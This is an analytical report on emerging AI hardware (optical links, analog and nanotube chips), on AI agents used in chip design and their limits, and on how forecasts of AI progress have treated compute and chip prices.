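Light has carried telephone calls through glass fibre since the late 1970s, and it now carries data between server racks in data centres. Using light to send data is easier than using it to do arithmetic.

An optical link tolerates moderate noise because it usually has to distinguish only a few levels of brightness, whereas optical multiplication needs an accurate value. A link also needs one modulator and one detector for each channel instead of a million interferometers. It has to convert signals between electrical and optical form at both ends, but over more than a few metres it uses less energy than copper, which loses more of the signal as distance and data rate increase. The processors at either end can run their existing software.

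Chipmakers are now moving the conversion between electrical and optical signals closer to the processor. In most data centres it happens in a module at the edge of the equipment, which the electrical signal has to reach through copper. In 2025 Nvidia announced network switches with the optical parts inside the chip's package, made with TSMC. Nvidia says this cuts the power used by a 1.6-terabit-per-second connection from 30 watts to 9, or from about 19 picojoules per bit to 6. Lightmatter has also turned to optical links, and its main product, Passage, uses light to connect electronic chips.

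### Does an existing foundry help?

Most of these chips keep the silicon transistor, so their makers can use at least part of a standard process.

| Technology | Manufacturing | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth, Loihi, NorthPole | Standard process | Working chips, used mainly in research |
| EnCharge's capacitors | Standard process | Announced, no known customers |
| Mythic's flash | Existing flash process | First chip made, second due in 2027 |
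| TetraMem's RRAM | Commercial process with a memory layer | Evaluation kits due |
| IBM's phase-change and bonded flash chips | Standard chips with added layers or bonding | Laboratory prototypes |
| Photonic arithmetic | Silicon photonics lines, separate lasers | Demonstrations and early systems |
| Optical links | Silicon photonics lines, separate lasers | In wide commercial use |

Access to a foundry affects how quickly a company can build a working chip of useful size, but it has much less bearing on whether the chip sells. TrueNorth, made on a standard process in 2014, had billions of transistors in its first version but never became a commercial product. Unconventional AI had a test chip within a year of raising its money. Optical links and chips that do arithmetic with light are made on the same production lines, but only the links sell in large numbers. The links solved a problem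 that customers already had, and customers didn't have to accept lower accuracy or rewrite their programs to use them.

Adding memory layers to a chip delays its move to newer manufacturing processes. RRAM has reached 12 nm, while leading digital chips are at 2 nm, and ordinary embedded flash is hard to make below about 28 nm. The converters and digital circuits beside the memory therefore use older, less efficient transistors. IBM and Micron made the logic chip separately and bonded it to a memory wafer, which lets each part use the process that suits it best.

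### Carbon nanotubes

Replacing the silicon in the transistor itself is harder. A carbon nanotube is a sheet of carbon one atom thick, rolled into a tube about a nanometre wide. It conducts current easily and a gate can switch the current off at low voltage, so in theory nanotube processors could be several times as energy-efficient as silicon ones.

In 2019 a group at MIT, working with the chipmaker Analog Devices, built a 16-bit processor called RV16X-NANO from more than 14,000 nanotube transistors. It ran a short program that printed a greeting. The transistors worked in complementary pairs, as in CMOS. The group used standard design software and many ordinary manufacturing steps.

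The main difficulty was purity. Some nanotubes behave like metal and never switch off, and after purification about one tube in 10,000 was still metallic. Engineers had thought a large processor would need no more than one in 100 million. The group found that metallic tubes spoil some combinations of logic gates much more than others, and avoided the worst combinations. The design could then tolerate 10,000 times as many metallic tubes. This saved decades of work on purification, or possibly made it unnecessary, with little extra energy use or loss of speed.

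In 2020 the same group cut the time a wafer soaks in nanotube solution from 48 hours to 150 seconds, and made nanotube transistors in two commercial silicon facilities, one of them run by the foundry SkyWater. Much of the equipment in a silicon fab can therefore make nanotube chips, so the $10 billion price of a new fab overstates the cost of entry.

Nanotube chips are still far behind silicon. A Peking University group built a nanotube version of the TPU's systolic array in 2024, with 3,000 transistors and nine computing units. It scored 88 percent on a handwritten-digit test where ordinary software scores over 99 percent. A B200 has 208 billion transistors, about 14 million times as many as RV16X-NANO. If nanotube transistor counts doubled every two years, closing that gap would take 48 years. Nanotube makers should take less time because they can borrow silicon's tools, but they also have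 to make the transistors smaller, more uniform and much faster before a large chip would be worth buying.

Communications of the ACM's *The Future of Semiconductors* found no evidence that nanotubes would bring a major gain, and expected them to extend Moore's law by a generation or two at best. The processor built since then shows that complex nanotube circuits can work, but its transistors were far larger and slower than silicon's, so it does not change that estimate.

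## AI that designs chips: which delays it can shorten

Google had its first TPU in use 15 months after starting the project, while Cerebras, Groq and Graphcore each took two to four years to design and make its first AI chip. Engineers do most of the design on computers, and AI systems can now do part of that work. Manufacturing and testing take the rest of the time, and faster software shortens them much less.

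### The stages of a new chip

Engineers begin with a specification of the chip's functions, speed and power. They describe the logic in a hardware language, which looks like a programming language, then simulate the circuit and search for errors. Layout software converts the description into millions or billions of small cells, places them and connects them with wires. Engineers revise the design until every signal arrives within one clock cycle, then send it to the foundry.

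Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) say in *Design Conductor* that the whole effort for a leading-edge chip takes hundreds of engineers 18 to 36 months and costs more than $400 million. They work for Verkor, a start-up developing a design agent, and give no source for these figures, but the cost is in line with IBS's estimate of $540 million for a 5 nm chip.

| Stage | Time or cost at the leading edge | Kind of work |
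|---|---|---|
| Specification, logic design and layout | Under half of project time | Computation and judgement |
| Verification | 50–60% of project time | Computation and judgement |
| Masks | Over $30 million a set at 2 nm | Computation, then physical |
| Wafer processing | 14–20 weeks | Physical |
| Packaging and testing | About 6 weeks | Physical |
| Heat test for reliability | Typically 1,000 hours, or 6 weeks | Physical |
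| Software | Alongside the design and after launch | Computation |

*AgentDV* (2026), a paper on automated testing, gives the share for verification, and Krishna, Krishna and Chin's *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) gives the price of the masks. In 2021, the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, gave the times for wafer processing and packaging.

Suppose design takes 18 months, and fabrication and testing take 9. Halving the design time cuts the total by a third, from 27 months to 18. Even if design took no time, the chip would still take 9 months.

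| Design time | Total if the first chip works | Total if a second fabrication run is needed |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 27 months | 36 months |
| 9 months | 18 months | 27 months |
| 1.8 months | 10.8 months | 19.8 months |
| None | 9 months | 18 months |

A single serious bug can therefore cancel the benefit of halving the design time. Some repairs change only the upper layers of wiring and take less time than a full run, but second runs are common. In a 2024 survey for Siemens, which sells verification software, only 14 percent of chip projects reached production without a second run.

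Saving nine months matters a great deal in the market for AI chips. If Nvidia's performance per dollar keeps rising 49 percent a year, a rival that needs 27 months to launch a chip has to aim for 2.5 times Nvidia's current level to match it at launch, compared with 1.8 times if the rival needs 18 months.

### AlphaChip and its critics

The best-known use of AI in chip design is Google's layout method, later named AlphaChip, which Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2021. The program places the large components of a block, mostly memories, on a grid one at a time. Conventional software fills in the small cells, and the layout is scored on the estimated length and crowding of the wires. The program uses these scores to improve by trial and error, and trains on earlier blocks before it starts on a new one. They reported that it matched or beat human experts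 in under six hours, on a task that took engineers months.

Other researchers doubted that Google's method beat existing software. In 2023 Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method and compared it with a commercial tool and with simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that makes random changes and mostly keeps those that improve the design. Both usually did better than the Google method. Igor Markov, who works for the chip-design software company Synopsys, argued that the *Nature* paper left out data needed to reproduce its results and compared the method with weak alternatives.

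Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in 2024 that the San Diego group had not first trained the system on earlier blocks, had used far less computing power and had stopped training too soon. The first objection is weaker than it sounds, because Google had written in the instructions for its public code that training from scratch gave comparable results on a test circuit. *Nature* reviewed Google's paper and, in 2024, let it stand with an addendum.

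Google has used AlphaChip in several generations of the TPU. In the sixth, AlphaChip laid out 25 blocks with wires 6.2 percent shorter on average than in the engineers' layouts. So the method works well enough for chips that Google makes in large numbers. But Google made this comparison itself, on private designs, and against its engineers rather than the best rival software, so the public evidence does not settle whether reinforcement learning is the best way to place components.

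Less disputed tools have also reached production. By early 2023, Synopsys customers had taped out more than 100 chips using its AI software for choosing layout settings, and SK hynix reported a chip 5 percent smaller as a result. Figures for labour saved are rare, but Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, said in 2022 that moving the company's library of standard cells to a new process used to take about ten people most of a year, and that a couple of GPUs could now do 92 percent of the cells in a few days. That saves perhaps 100 person-months, compared with the 7,200 needed for a two-year project with 300 engineers.

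### Agents that write and check designs

Newer systems use language models to carry out many stages in a row. Verkor's agent, Design Conductor, turned a 219-word specification for a simple processor into a complete layout in 12 hours. It wrote the logic, tested each part, and checked the processor's behaviour against a trusted simulator. When signals arrived too late, it changed the logic and tried again. The design reached 1.48 gigahertz, short of the 1.6 requested. Krishna and colleagues compare its speed to that of a cheap Intel processor from around 2011.

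Excluding its memory, the processor covers about 0.003 square millimetres, and the largest chip a scanner can print is about 300,000 times that size. The agent also used a 7 nm design kit that universities created for research. The kit does not match any foundry's process, so a manufacturer could not make this layout without further work.

Two months later Verkor used a new version of the agent, with newer models, for a much harder task. Google had recently announced a way to compress the data that a language model keeps in memory during a conversation. The agent designed an accelerator for this method in 80 hours, starting from the research paper, existing software and a page of instructions. It fitted the design, with a 125 megahertz clock, to an FPGA, a chip that users can rewire after manufacture. On a 16 nm process the design would cover about 5.7 square millimetres.

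This is strong evidence that agents can turn an idea into a working circuit description. The agent also found and fixed a serious inaccuracy in its own circuit for calculating exponentials. The evidence about finished products is weaker, because the agent had instructions to leave out error handling and, for lack of computing power, tested the complete model on only 64 tokens of context. Verkor's papers report simulations and layouts but no manufactured chip.

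A start-up went further in November 2026 and had AI agents invent a new processor architecture, called Frostbite. Downing (2026) reports in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* that Frostbite had 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simple conventional core, or 3.83 times on the 15 programs that AI had not tuned. These figures come from tests before manufacture. Like any new architecture, Frostbite will also need software.

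The established toolmakers now sell agents too. Synopsys plans to make a set of seven specialised agents generally available by the end of 2026, according to Downing's *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (2026). Its rivals Cadence and Siemens have their own, and all of these agents still depend on older design software, as Downing notes in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026*. Some agents do narrow tasks. Evertiq's *Siemens, TSMC advance AI-powered chip design automation* (2026) describes one that repairs layout errors, such as two wires running too close together.

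Sellers' estimates of the time saved vary widely. Siemens advertises up to a tenfold reduction in design time (Design & Reuse's *Siemens EDA Says AI Can Cut Chip Design Time*), and the start-up Cognichip promises days instead of months (Tom's Hardware's *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times*). TSMC more modestly expects its new AI Design Kit, which gives AI agents the foundry's knowledge of its A14 process, to shorten a typical development cycle from about 18 months to 12 or less. Faisal (2026), in *TSMC Unveils an AI Design Kit That Lets AI Agents Design Chips*, notes that this is a projection and TSMC has not shown agents taking a chip from specification to tape-out without human help.

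The kit covers only layout, which is becoming harder. A14 has 3.6 times as many design rules as TSMC's 5 nm process, so some of the time that agents save will go towards meeting the additional rules. *Silicon is starting to design silicon* (Shilov, 2026) lists OpenAI's chip Jalapeño as an example of AI in chipmaking. A finished chip is better evidence than a simulation, but measuring the time saved would also require a good estimate of how long the project would have taken without AI.

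### Do hard problems set a limit?

*Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)*, a post on the blog Splitting Infinity, argues that AI won't revolutionise chip design because optimising logic and placing cells are NP-hard problems. No known method always finds the best answer to such problems in a reasonable time. For instance, 1,000 components can be arranged on a grid of 1,000 squares in more than 10^2,500 ways.

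Engineers don't need the best possible layout. Existing tools produce good approximations, and AI can improve on them without solving the general problem. We can't infer from the problem's NP-hardness how much improvement is still possible. AlphaChip's 6.2 percent gain and SK hynix's 5 percent suggest that AI improves the quality of the layout itself only modestly. Separately, AI can save months of engineers' time even when the layout is no better.

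Splitting Infinity adds that such gains come only once, because a company can use one design indefinitely after hardware stops improving. But the same post predicts at least 25 more years of hardware progress. Companies will keep needing new designs during that time, and Google now produces two TPU models a year.

Verification is a bigger obstacle. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible pairs of inputs, and testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take about 585 years. Verkor's agent tested its 32-bit adder on 918,000 cases. Mathematical proof can cover every case for a small circuit like this, but is much harder for a whole processor, where an error may depend on a long sequence of events.

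In *AgentDV*, an agent writes tests, discards any that will not run, and measures which lines and branches of the design the rest exercise. It then writes more tests for the parts they missed, repeating the process to fill the gaps. This automates tedious work, though a test can exercise a faulty line without revealing the fault. An agent that writes both the circuit and its tests may also misread the specification the same way in both. *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?* (2026) guards against this by giving agents one public test and judging their circuits with hidden tests that include unusual cases.

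In Verkor's projects, verification and getting signals to arrive on time used the most computing, much as they use the most labour in human teams. Krishna and colleagues found that human review of the agent's work had become the main bottleneck. Their earlier prediction, that agents will allow teams to tape out the most complex chips in 3 to 6 months, depends on reviewers trusting designs they have not examined in detail. Companies will be slow to trust such designs because a set of masks costs more than $30 million.

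### Cheaper designs and dependence on foundries

Agents may lower the cost of developing a chip more than they bring forward its delivery date. Masks make up less than a tenth of the $400 million estimate, and much of the rest is engineering. If each TPU v7 saves Google $22,400, a $500 million design pays for itself after about 22,000 chips. If agents cut that fixed cost to $100 million, it would take only about 4,500. Custom chips could then be worth designing for many uses that are too small to justify them today, provided the foundry has wafers to spare.

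AI could reduce some kinds of lock-in and increase others. Krishna and colleagues expect agents that can operate any design software to make it easier to change toolmakers. Such agents can also port programs to an unfamiliar chip. But TSMC intends to keep its AI Design Kit proprietary, so designers who rely on it may find it harder to move to another foundry. The maker of a new device would have to build comparable knowledge from scratch.

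### From new designs to new processes

Production fabs already use AI. TSMC uses Nvidia's hardware and software to control its processes and find defects a few nanometres across, according to NVIDIA (2026). It also uses them to calculate mask shapes. Light blurs the pattern as a scanner prints it, so engineers distort the mask to compensate, which takes an enormous amount of computing. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA, TSMC Integrate AI into Semiconductor Fabs* reports a 20 to 50 percent improvement in time or cost for this calculation. Much of the improvement may come from running the calculation on GPUs rather than from AI. If the calculation took a month, halving that time would save about two weeks out of 27 months.

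Simulation is speeding up more. The same announcement describes chemistry simulations that run 50 times faster on average. SK hynix trains neural networks to imitate slow physical simulations of its manufacturing steps and devices (NVIDIA). Engineers can then examine many more options before using any wafers.

AI that searches for new materials is further from use in chip manufacturing. In 2023 Google DeepMind published a list of about 380,000 crystals that its AI system predicted would be stable. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined some of them and found few that were all new, credible and useful. To use a new material, a chipmaker would also need to deposit it evenly, etch it and keep it from contaminating the rest of the wafer.

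Tuning a process requires experiments, and each takes time. In 2023, Keren Kanarik and colleagues at the equipment maker Lam Research turned the task into a game in which engineers and algorithms competed to develop a simulated etching step at the lowest cost. The engineers did better early on, when data was scarce, and the algorithms did better at the final adjustments. When an expert started and an algorithm finished, the cost fell by half. The game left out the noise and breakdowns of a real fab, but it suggests that AI can shorten development by reducing the number of experiments.

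AI cannot do much to shorten each experimental run, so reducing the number of runs matters. If a wafer takes 17 weeks to process, engineers can complete only three full runs a year when each builds on the results of the last. Ten such runs take more than three years, and five take about 20 months. In practice, engineers with enough wafers and machines shorten the wait by running experiments in parallel and testing single steps separately.

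Construction is slower still. VerWey calculated in 2021 that fabs built between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to production. Even when a fab exists, designers have to wait for its process to be ready. Volume production on TSMC's A14 process is nearly two years away, according to *TSMC Opens Its 1.4nm A14 Chip Node for Design* (Faisal, 2026), so an agent that finished designing an A14 processor tomorrow would not make production start any sooner.

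For new devices, AI may help most by finding designs that tolerate imperfect manufacturing. The MIT group that built a carbon nanotube processor made its design tolerant without AI agents, by choosing the logic gates carefully. An agent could search for similar workarounds for other materials, but someone would still have to make the devices and measure how they fail.

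## What forecasters of AI have assumed about new hardware

Most forecasts of advanced AI depend on how much computing power developers will be able to afford, so forecasters have to make assumptions about chips. They have usually extended a past trend in prices without asking which kind of chip would continue it. Several of these forecasts are now old enough to check against what happened.

### Brain emulation and the cost of fabs

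Gwern's *Slowing Moore's Law* (2012) argued that governments could delay whole brain emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a particular human brain, by regulating chip fabs. Emulation would need enormous computing power, which depended on Moore's law, and Moore's law depended on increasingly expensive fabs owned by a handful of companies. Gwern expected slower hardware progress to hold back emulation more than AI built from scratch, which might succeed on a modest computer with better algorithms.

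The lowest estimate that Gwern cites for emulating a human brain is 10^18 operations a second, a speed that a supercomputer was expected to reach by 2019. The American machine Frontier reached it in 2022. The figures in Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) imply that the data centre OpenAI planned for 2026 in Abilene, Texas, would manage about 10^21, though at lower precision. Nobody has emulated a human brain, so either the lowest estimate was too low or something else is missing, such as a way to scan a brain in enough detail. AI built from scratch has advanced much further, but it also turned out to need huge numbers of chips, so a slowdown at the fabs would have delayed it too.

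Gwern was right that chipmaking would stay concentrated, but overestimated how much fabs would cost. Gwern thought a leading fab might cost more than $100 billion, adjusted for inflation, in the 2020s or 2030s, and quoted an investor's 2004 claim that the price was doubling every three years. A fab cost about $5 billion in 2010 and costs $20–30 billion now, so the price has doubled every six to eight years. At that pace it would pass $100 billion between the late 2030s and the mid-2040s, or later if adjusted for inflation.

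### Cotra and the price of compute

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of the foundation Open Philanthropy published a forecast known as Bio Anchors. She estimated how many operations it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy, using comparisons such as the computing done by a human brain, and then worked out when a developer could afford that many. Her model assumes that the price of computing halves every 2.5 years, so that a dollar buys 32 percent more each year, until the price stops falling in the late 2070s. The median date in her forecast was in the early 2050s.

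A blogger called Nostalgebraist objected that the whole model amounted to little more than the assumption that Moore's law would continue. This is a fair criticism of the later dates. For AI to arrive in 2050, the price of computing must halve ten more times after 2025, making it a thousand times cheaper, and Cotra did not say what kind of chip would achieve that. The criticism matters much less if AI arrives by 2030, after only two halvings.

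Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviewed Cotra's forecast in February 2026, drawing on a report card by John Crox. It found that her estimates were close for spending and the price of computing but far too low for algorithmic progress. She expected better algorithms to make training about 30 percent more efficient each year, but the actual gain was about 200 percent. As a result, effective compute, which counts both the operations available and how well algorithms use them, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she expected. If she had assumed that chips improve 49 percent a year, the rate Epoch AI has since measured, her forecast would have risen only to about 4.1-fold.

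Tom Davidson extended the model in 2023 to include AI that helps with AI research, which moved the median date to 2043. Crox used the same model with measured growth rates instead of the original guesses and got 2030. So the forecast moved by more than a decade without any new assumption about hardware.

Professional forecasters did worse on chips than Cotra. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares her figures with those from a 2022 tournament that included "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on other questions. The superforecasters' median answers implied that the price of computing would halve every 4.1 years, which means 18 percent more computing per dollar each year. They also expected the most expensive training run up to 2025 to cost about $35 million, while Cotra expected $1 billion. Nesov puts the cost of a leading training system of 2024 at $4–5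 billion. If such a system lasts four years and a run occupies it for three and a half months, the run uses up about $330 million of the system's value. By that estimate, Cotra was too high by a factor of three and the superforecasters were too low by a factor of nine.

### Constantin's memory limit

Constantin, in *The Transistor Cliff* (2023), asked what would happen to AI if chips stopped improving, and set out several scenarios. In one, stacked circuits keep Moore's law going until 2040 and processor speed rises by five orders of magnitude. In the most pessimistic, memory limits AI long before transistors do. DRAM bandwidth had grown 30-fold in 20 years, while processors had become 90,000 times faster. If the compute used in training runs could grow no faster than memory bandwidth, it could rise only about threefold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040, and Constantin wrote that GPT-5 would then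 arrive in 2040.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and by November 2026 Epoch AI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra. Training compute is a better test than version numbers, which are only company labels. It has grown about fivefold a year, and at that rate it would reach the threefold increase allowed for 2030 in about eight months.

Constantin was right that computing performance would grow faster than memory bandwidth. Between Nvidia's P100 of 2016 and its GB300 of 2025, memory bandwidth rose about 11-fold while computing performance rose 200-fold. But her calculation held constant the batch size, the number of examples a model processes before it updates its weights. With larger batches, a chip does more computation with each weight it fetches. Developers also bought more chips, each with its own memory. Constantin had mentioned both HBM and training methods that fetch less data as possible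 solutions, so she partly foresaw why the scenario failed.

Memory did become a constraint, but mainly because the shortage of HBM limited how many AI chips companies could make.

Constantin's hopes for new hardware also look too high so far. She thought stacking and packaging could raise transistor density at least tenfold by 2030, but TSMC promises an increase of 40 to 50 percent by 2028 from its 2 nm and A14 processes together. She thought switches other than transistors might bring a gain of five to a thousand times, though she called this very uncertain. None has yet contributed to AI training.

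### Specialised hardware and changes of method

An entry in a 2023 essay contest on AI forecasts, written from the viewpoint of the semiconductor industry, argued that hardware specialisation is an obstacle to rapid growth through paradigm changes, because chips and factories designed for one kind of calculation cannot quickly switch to another. It also pointed out that chipmakers have used better computers to design better computers for decades, without the runaway growth that some models predict for AI.

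The first argument resembles Hooker's hardware lottery, and events have not really tested it. Astral Codex Ten finds no paradigm change since 2020. The biggest innovation was the reasoning models of 2024, which work through a problem at length before answering, and these ran on chips that companies already owned. If the next important idea does not reduce to large matrix multiplications, hardware specialisation could delay it by the two to four years it takes to design and make a new chip, or longer if it also needs a new device.

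The comparison with chipmaking is harder to judge because better computers helped engineers do research, while forecasts of runaway growth assume that AI will replace the engineers.

### What drives growth in training compute

Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the compute used to train leading language models had grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training costs had grown 3.5-fold a year, and the performance per dollar of AI chips had grown 49 percent a year. Together, these two rates give growth of 5.2-fold a year, close to the total, although the chip figure covers only the years since 2023. On a logarithmic scale, which suits growth rates that multiply, about three quarters of the growth came from higher spending and one quarter from better chips.

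Even with unlimited money, training could not keep growing at this pace for long. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year, its share of the world's AI chips doubles every year and would rise from 1 percent to 100 percent in less than seven years.

The table gives the time needed for more training compute at different rates of growth. The lower rates apply if spending levels off.

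| Growth per year | Basis | Years to 10 times as much | Years to 2,000 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | Epoch AI, training compute since 2020 | 1.4 | 4.7 |
| 3.55-fold | Nesov, 2022–2028 | 1.8 | 6 |
| 1.49-fold | Epoch AI, better chips alone | 5.8 | 19 |
| 1.4-fold | Nesov, better chips alone | 6.8 | 23 |
| 1.3-fold | Epoch AI's estimate of October 2024 | 8.8 | 29 |

The last row comes from Rahman (2024), *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*. Epoch AI's own figure rose from 30 to 49 percent in two years, which shows how much the estimate depends on the period and the measure.

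Better algorithms would partly offset the slowdown. If they continue to triple the value of each operation every year, effective compute would still grow about 4.5-fold a year on constant spending, compared with 15-fold today. On a logarithmic scale, that is a little over half the present pace. But researchers need chips to test new algorithms, so algorithmic progress would probably slow too.

### Nesov's slowdown after 2028

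Nesov's forecast extrapolates from three generations of training systems. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips. The leading models of 2024 used about 100,000 H100s, and the Abilene site was to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026. Total computing speed rises about 160-fold over those four years, or 3.55-fold a year. The cost of a system rises from $4–5 billion in 2024 to $22–28 billion in 2026, and would reach $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030 if the trend continued.

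Nesov thinks companies might just about pay for the 2028 system but not for the 2030 one, unless AI has by then become a transformative commercial success. Training compute would have grown about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028. With no further growth in spending, another 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years, until about 2050. Developers would also have run out of natural text to train on. Nesov does not particularly expect this scenario, but cannot rule it out.

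One reader who replied expected a slowdown in compute by 2029 to show up clearly in AI progress only in 2031 or 2032. The same reader added that competition could remove Nvidia's profit margin, which would cut the cost of a data centre by 30 to 60 percent. Nesov answered that even a 60 percent cut saves less than three years out of 22, and that an early cut only speeds up the years before the slowdown.

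Another reader estimated future compute from the supply side, calculating that if chip production grows 30 percent a year and each chip's efficiency grows 20 percent, available compute grows about 1.56-fold a year. Nesov reached a similar rate by allowing that the largest AI companies of 2050 might each invest three times as much a year as the biggest projects of the late 2020s cost. This brings the date forward to about 2045. But Nesov did not expect steady growth, and thought investment would more likely slump in the early 2030s and then rise faster from a lower level.

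The most serious reply is that the forecast may be too optimistic, because chip sales pay for chip research. If spending on AI chips stops growing, research budgets may stop growing too, and the 40 percent annual improvement may not last. Nesov treats that figure as a long-run trend, not as something that can be derived from known technology. The trend looks hard to sustain. An improvement of 49 percent a year for twenty years would make chips about 2,900 times as cost-effective. If TSMC raises density by a fifth every three years, smaller transistors would contribute a factor of only about 3.4. Design, packaging and cheaper production would have to provide the rest, and much of the recent gain came from changes designers cannot repeat indefinitely, such as using shorter numbers.

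Spending had not levelled off by the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's sales data, buyers spent $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of that year, up from $39 billion a year earlier. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, now has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, somewhat more than Nesov expected of Abilene. But Nesov projected a 2028 system equal to about 15 million H100s, and the largest site Epoch AI mentions for January 2028, Meta's Hyperion, should have the equivalent of 3.7 million. Companies can train one model across several sites, so this is only weak evidence that growth is already falling behind the projection.

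### What a tenfold gain would be worth

If a new device gave ten times the performance per dollar of the best standard chips on sale at the time, standard chips improving at 49 percent a year would need 5.8 years to match it. Training compute grows tenfold in 1.4 years, because spending grows as well. The device would therefore be worth 1.4 years of progress while spending continues to rise and 5.8 years after spending levels off. If chips gain only 10 percent a year by then, the device would be worth 24 years.

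These figures assume that the gain applies to the whole system. According to the discussion under Nesov's forecast, a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $50 billion, including $22 billion for Nvidia's equipment. If a new chip did the same work on the same power for a tenth of the price, the total would fall to about $30 billion. Each dollar would then buy 1.7 times as much computing, which equals about 15 months of chip progress or four months of growth in training compute. A chip that did ten times the work at the same price and power would be much more valuable, because buyers would also need only a tenth as many racks, cables and buildings for the same work.

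The timing of a hardware gain matters as much as its size. Suppose that reaching some level of AI takes 1,000 times the training compute that developers used at the end of 2026, without better algorithms.

| Case | When compute reaches 1,000 times the 2026 level |
|---|---|
| Compute keeps growing fivefold a year | Early 2031 |
| Spending levels off at the end of 2028, chips gain 49% a year | Early 2038 |
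| The same, with a tenfold device at the end of 2033 | End of 2033 |
| The same, with a tenfold device in 2040 | Early 2038 |

The device makes a four-year difference in the third case and none in the others. The third case is also generous, since it assumes that developers replace all their chips as soon as the device goes on sale.

Some forecasters assume that new hardware will arrive in time. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* fits a curve to the price of computing since 1900, across a series of technologies, and finds that progress speeds up. On that curve, the performance a dollar buys should now double in less than a year. The post attributes the slower growth in recent data to the levelling off of one paradigm, the GPU, and predicts that a faster one will replace it.

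This is possible, but the curve doesn't show what the successor would be. AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing* reports that computing became ten times cheaper about every four years over the previous quarter of a century, or about 78 percent a year, but improved more slowly between 2011 and 2017. The GPU's recent rate of 49 percent is also below the older one. For the long curve to continue, a new technology would have to be nearly ready today, and the most advanced candidate devices are still in laboratories or small trials.

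### Will lock-in slow AI when spending levels off?

If spending stops growing, training compute will grow much more slowly. This follows from arithmetic and depends little on the choice of forecast. Whether lock-in would be the cause is much less certain, because that would be true only if the industry could have built a better device and did not.

The past gives only limited support for this, because the rival devices that failed, from Josephson logic to Optane, had physical weaknesses as well as high costs. Lock-in may well have held back AI hardware somewhat, but nobody can say by how much, and most of any slowdown would come from the end of rapid growth in budgets.

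A long period of flat spending would also weaken lock-in. If standard chips improved more slowly as a result, a newcomer could survive delays that would put it out of business today. Buyers who could no longer raise their budgets would have more reason to try unfamiliar hardware. But investors would be less willing to risk $10 billion on a new process in a market that had stopped growing. Any benefit would take at least a decade to reach customers, judging by how long EUV took to get from trial machines to volume production.

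### Will advanced AI arrive before new hardware matters?

The record of past forecasts supports this view. The largest error in Cotra's model was about algorithms, and correcting it moved the expected date more than any plausible change in chip prices would have. Astral Codex Ten concludes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's, seems on track to arrive before Moore's law breaks down. Moore defined the law by the cost of a transistor, and by that measure it has already stalled. AI kept progressing because larger budgets and better architectures made up for the stall.

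AI forecasts with dates from the late 2020s to the early 2030s leave almost no time to bring a new device to market. A device that is only a laboratory prototype today would need a manufacturing process, a design kit and customers within about five years. None of the cases since the 1960s came close to that pace, even those backed by companies as rich as IBM and Intel.

New architectures, by contrast, have already affected timelines, because matrix units and larger packages account for much of the 49 percent a year. A specialised chip that a company starts designing now could be in use by 2029.

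The view depends on early dates for broadly capable AI. Astral Codex Ten gives the range of current opinion as the late 2020s to the 2040s. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including the two strongest on its index, on real tasks from its staff, and none met its standard for an employee. If broadly capable AI takes until the 2040s, a device whose development starts today could arrive first, when spending may have levelled off and the device would be most valuable.

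### Will AI break the lock-in itself?

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a paper from the research institute Forethought, distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI might speed up its own development. AI can write better AI software, do the research that leads to better chips, and, together with robots, build more fabs. Progress accelerates if doubling the effort put into a loop more than doubles its output, because that output then supplies the effort for the next round.

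| Feedback loop | Delay in each round | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 10^12 |
| Chip technology | Months to bring it into fabs, many more to print enough chips | 65% | 10^6 |
| Chip production | Years to build new fabs | 80% | 10^5 using energy captured on Earth |

Davidson and colleagues call their numbers very rough and leave out obstacles such as regulation. They base the 65 percent for chip technology on the historical record, where each doubling of hardware research brought about five doublings of computing per dollar. They expect future doublings of research to bring less, because chips are approaching physical limits, but still more than one doubling each. Much of the record comes from the years before 2005, when smaller transistors were also faster and used less energy, so the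 historical figure may need to be lowered a lot.

In this analysis, the current paradigm could deliver only a factor of about 100 of the millionfold improvement in chip technology. Improving at 49 percent a year, chips would reach that limit in less than 12 years. The remaining factor of 10,000 would require hardware that operates close to the minimum energy physics allows for an ordinary computing step, which standard silicon cannot do. So on these estimates, most of the chip loop's potential depends on new devices.

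The delays in the table are too short for new devices. Months is a reasonable estimate for bringing a new chip design to an existing production line, but TSMC's A14, an ordinary new process, will take about three years from its announcement to volume production, and EUV took much longer. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that materials research has very long delays. They reply that AI would shorten these over time, and that such research contributes only a small part of progress. The second reply is reasonable for the first factor of 100, but unconvincing for the remaining factor of 10,000, where most of the improvement would have to come from new materials and devices.

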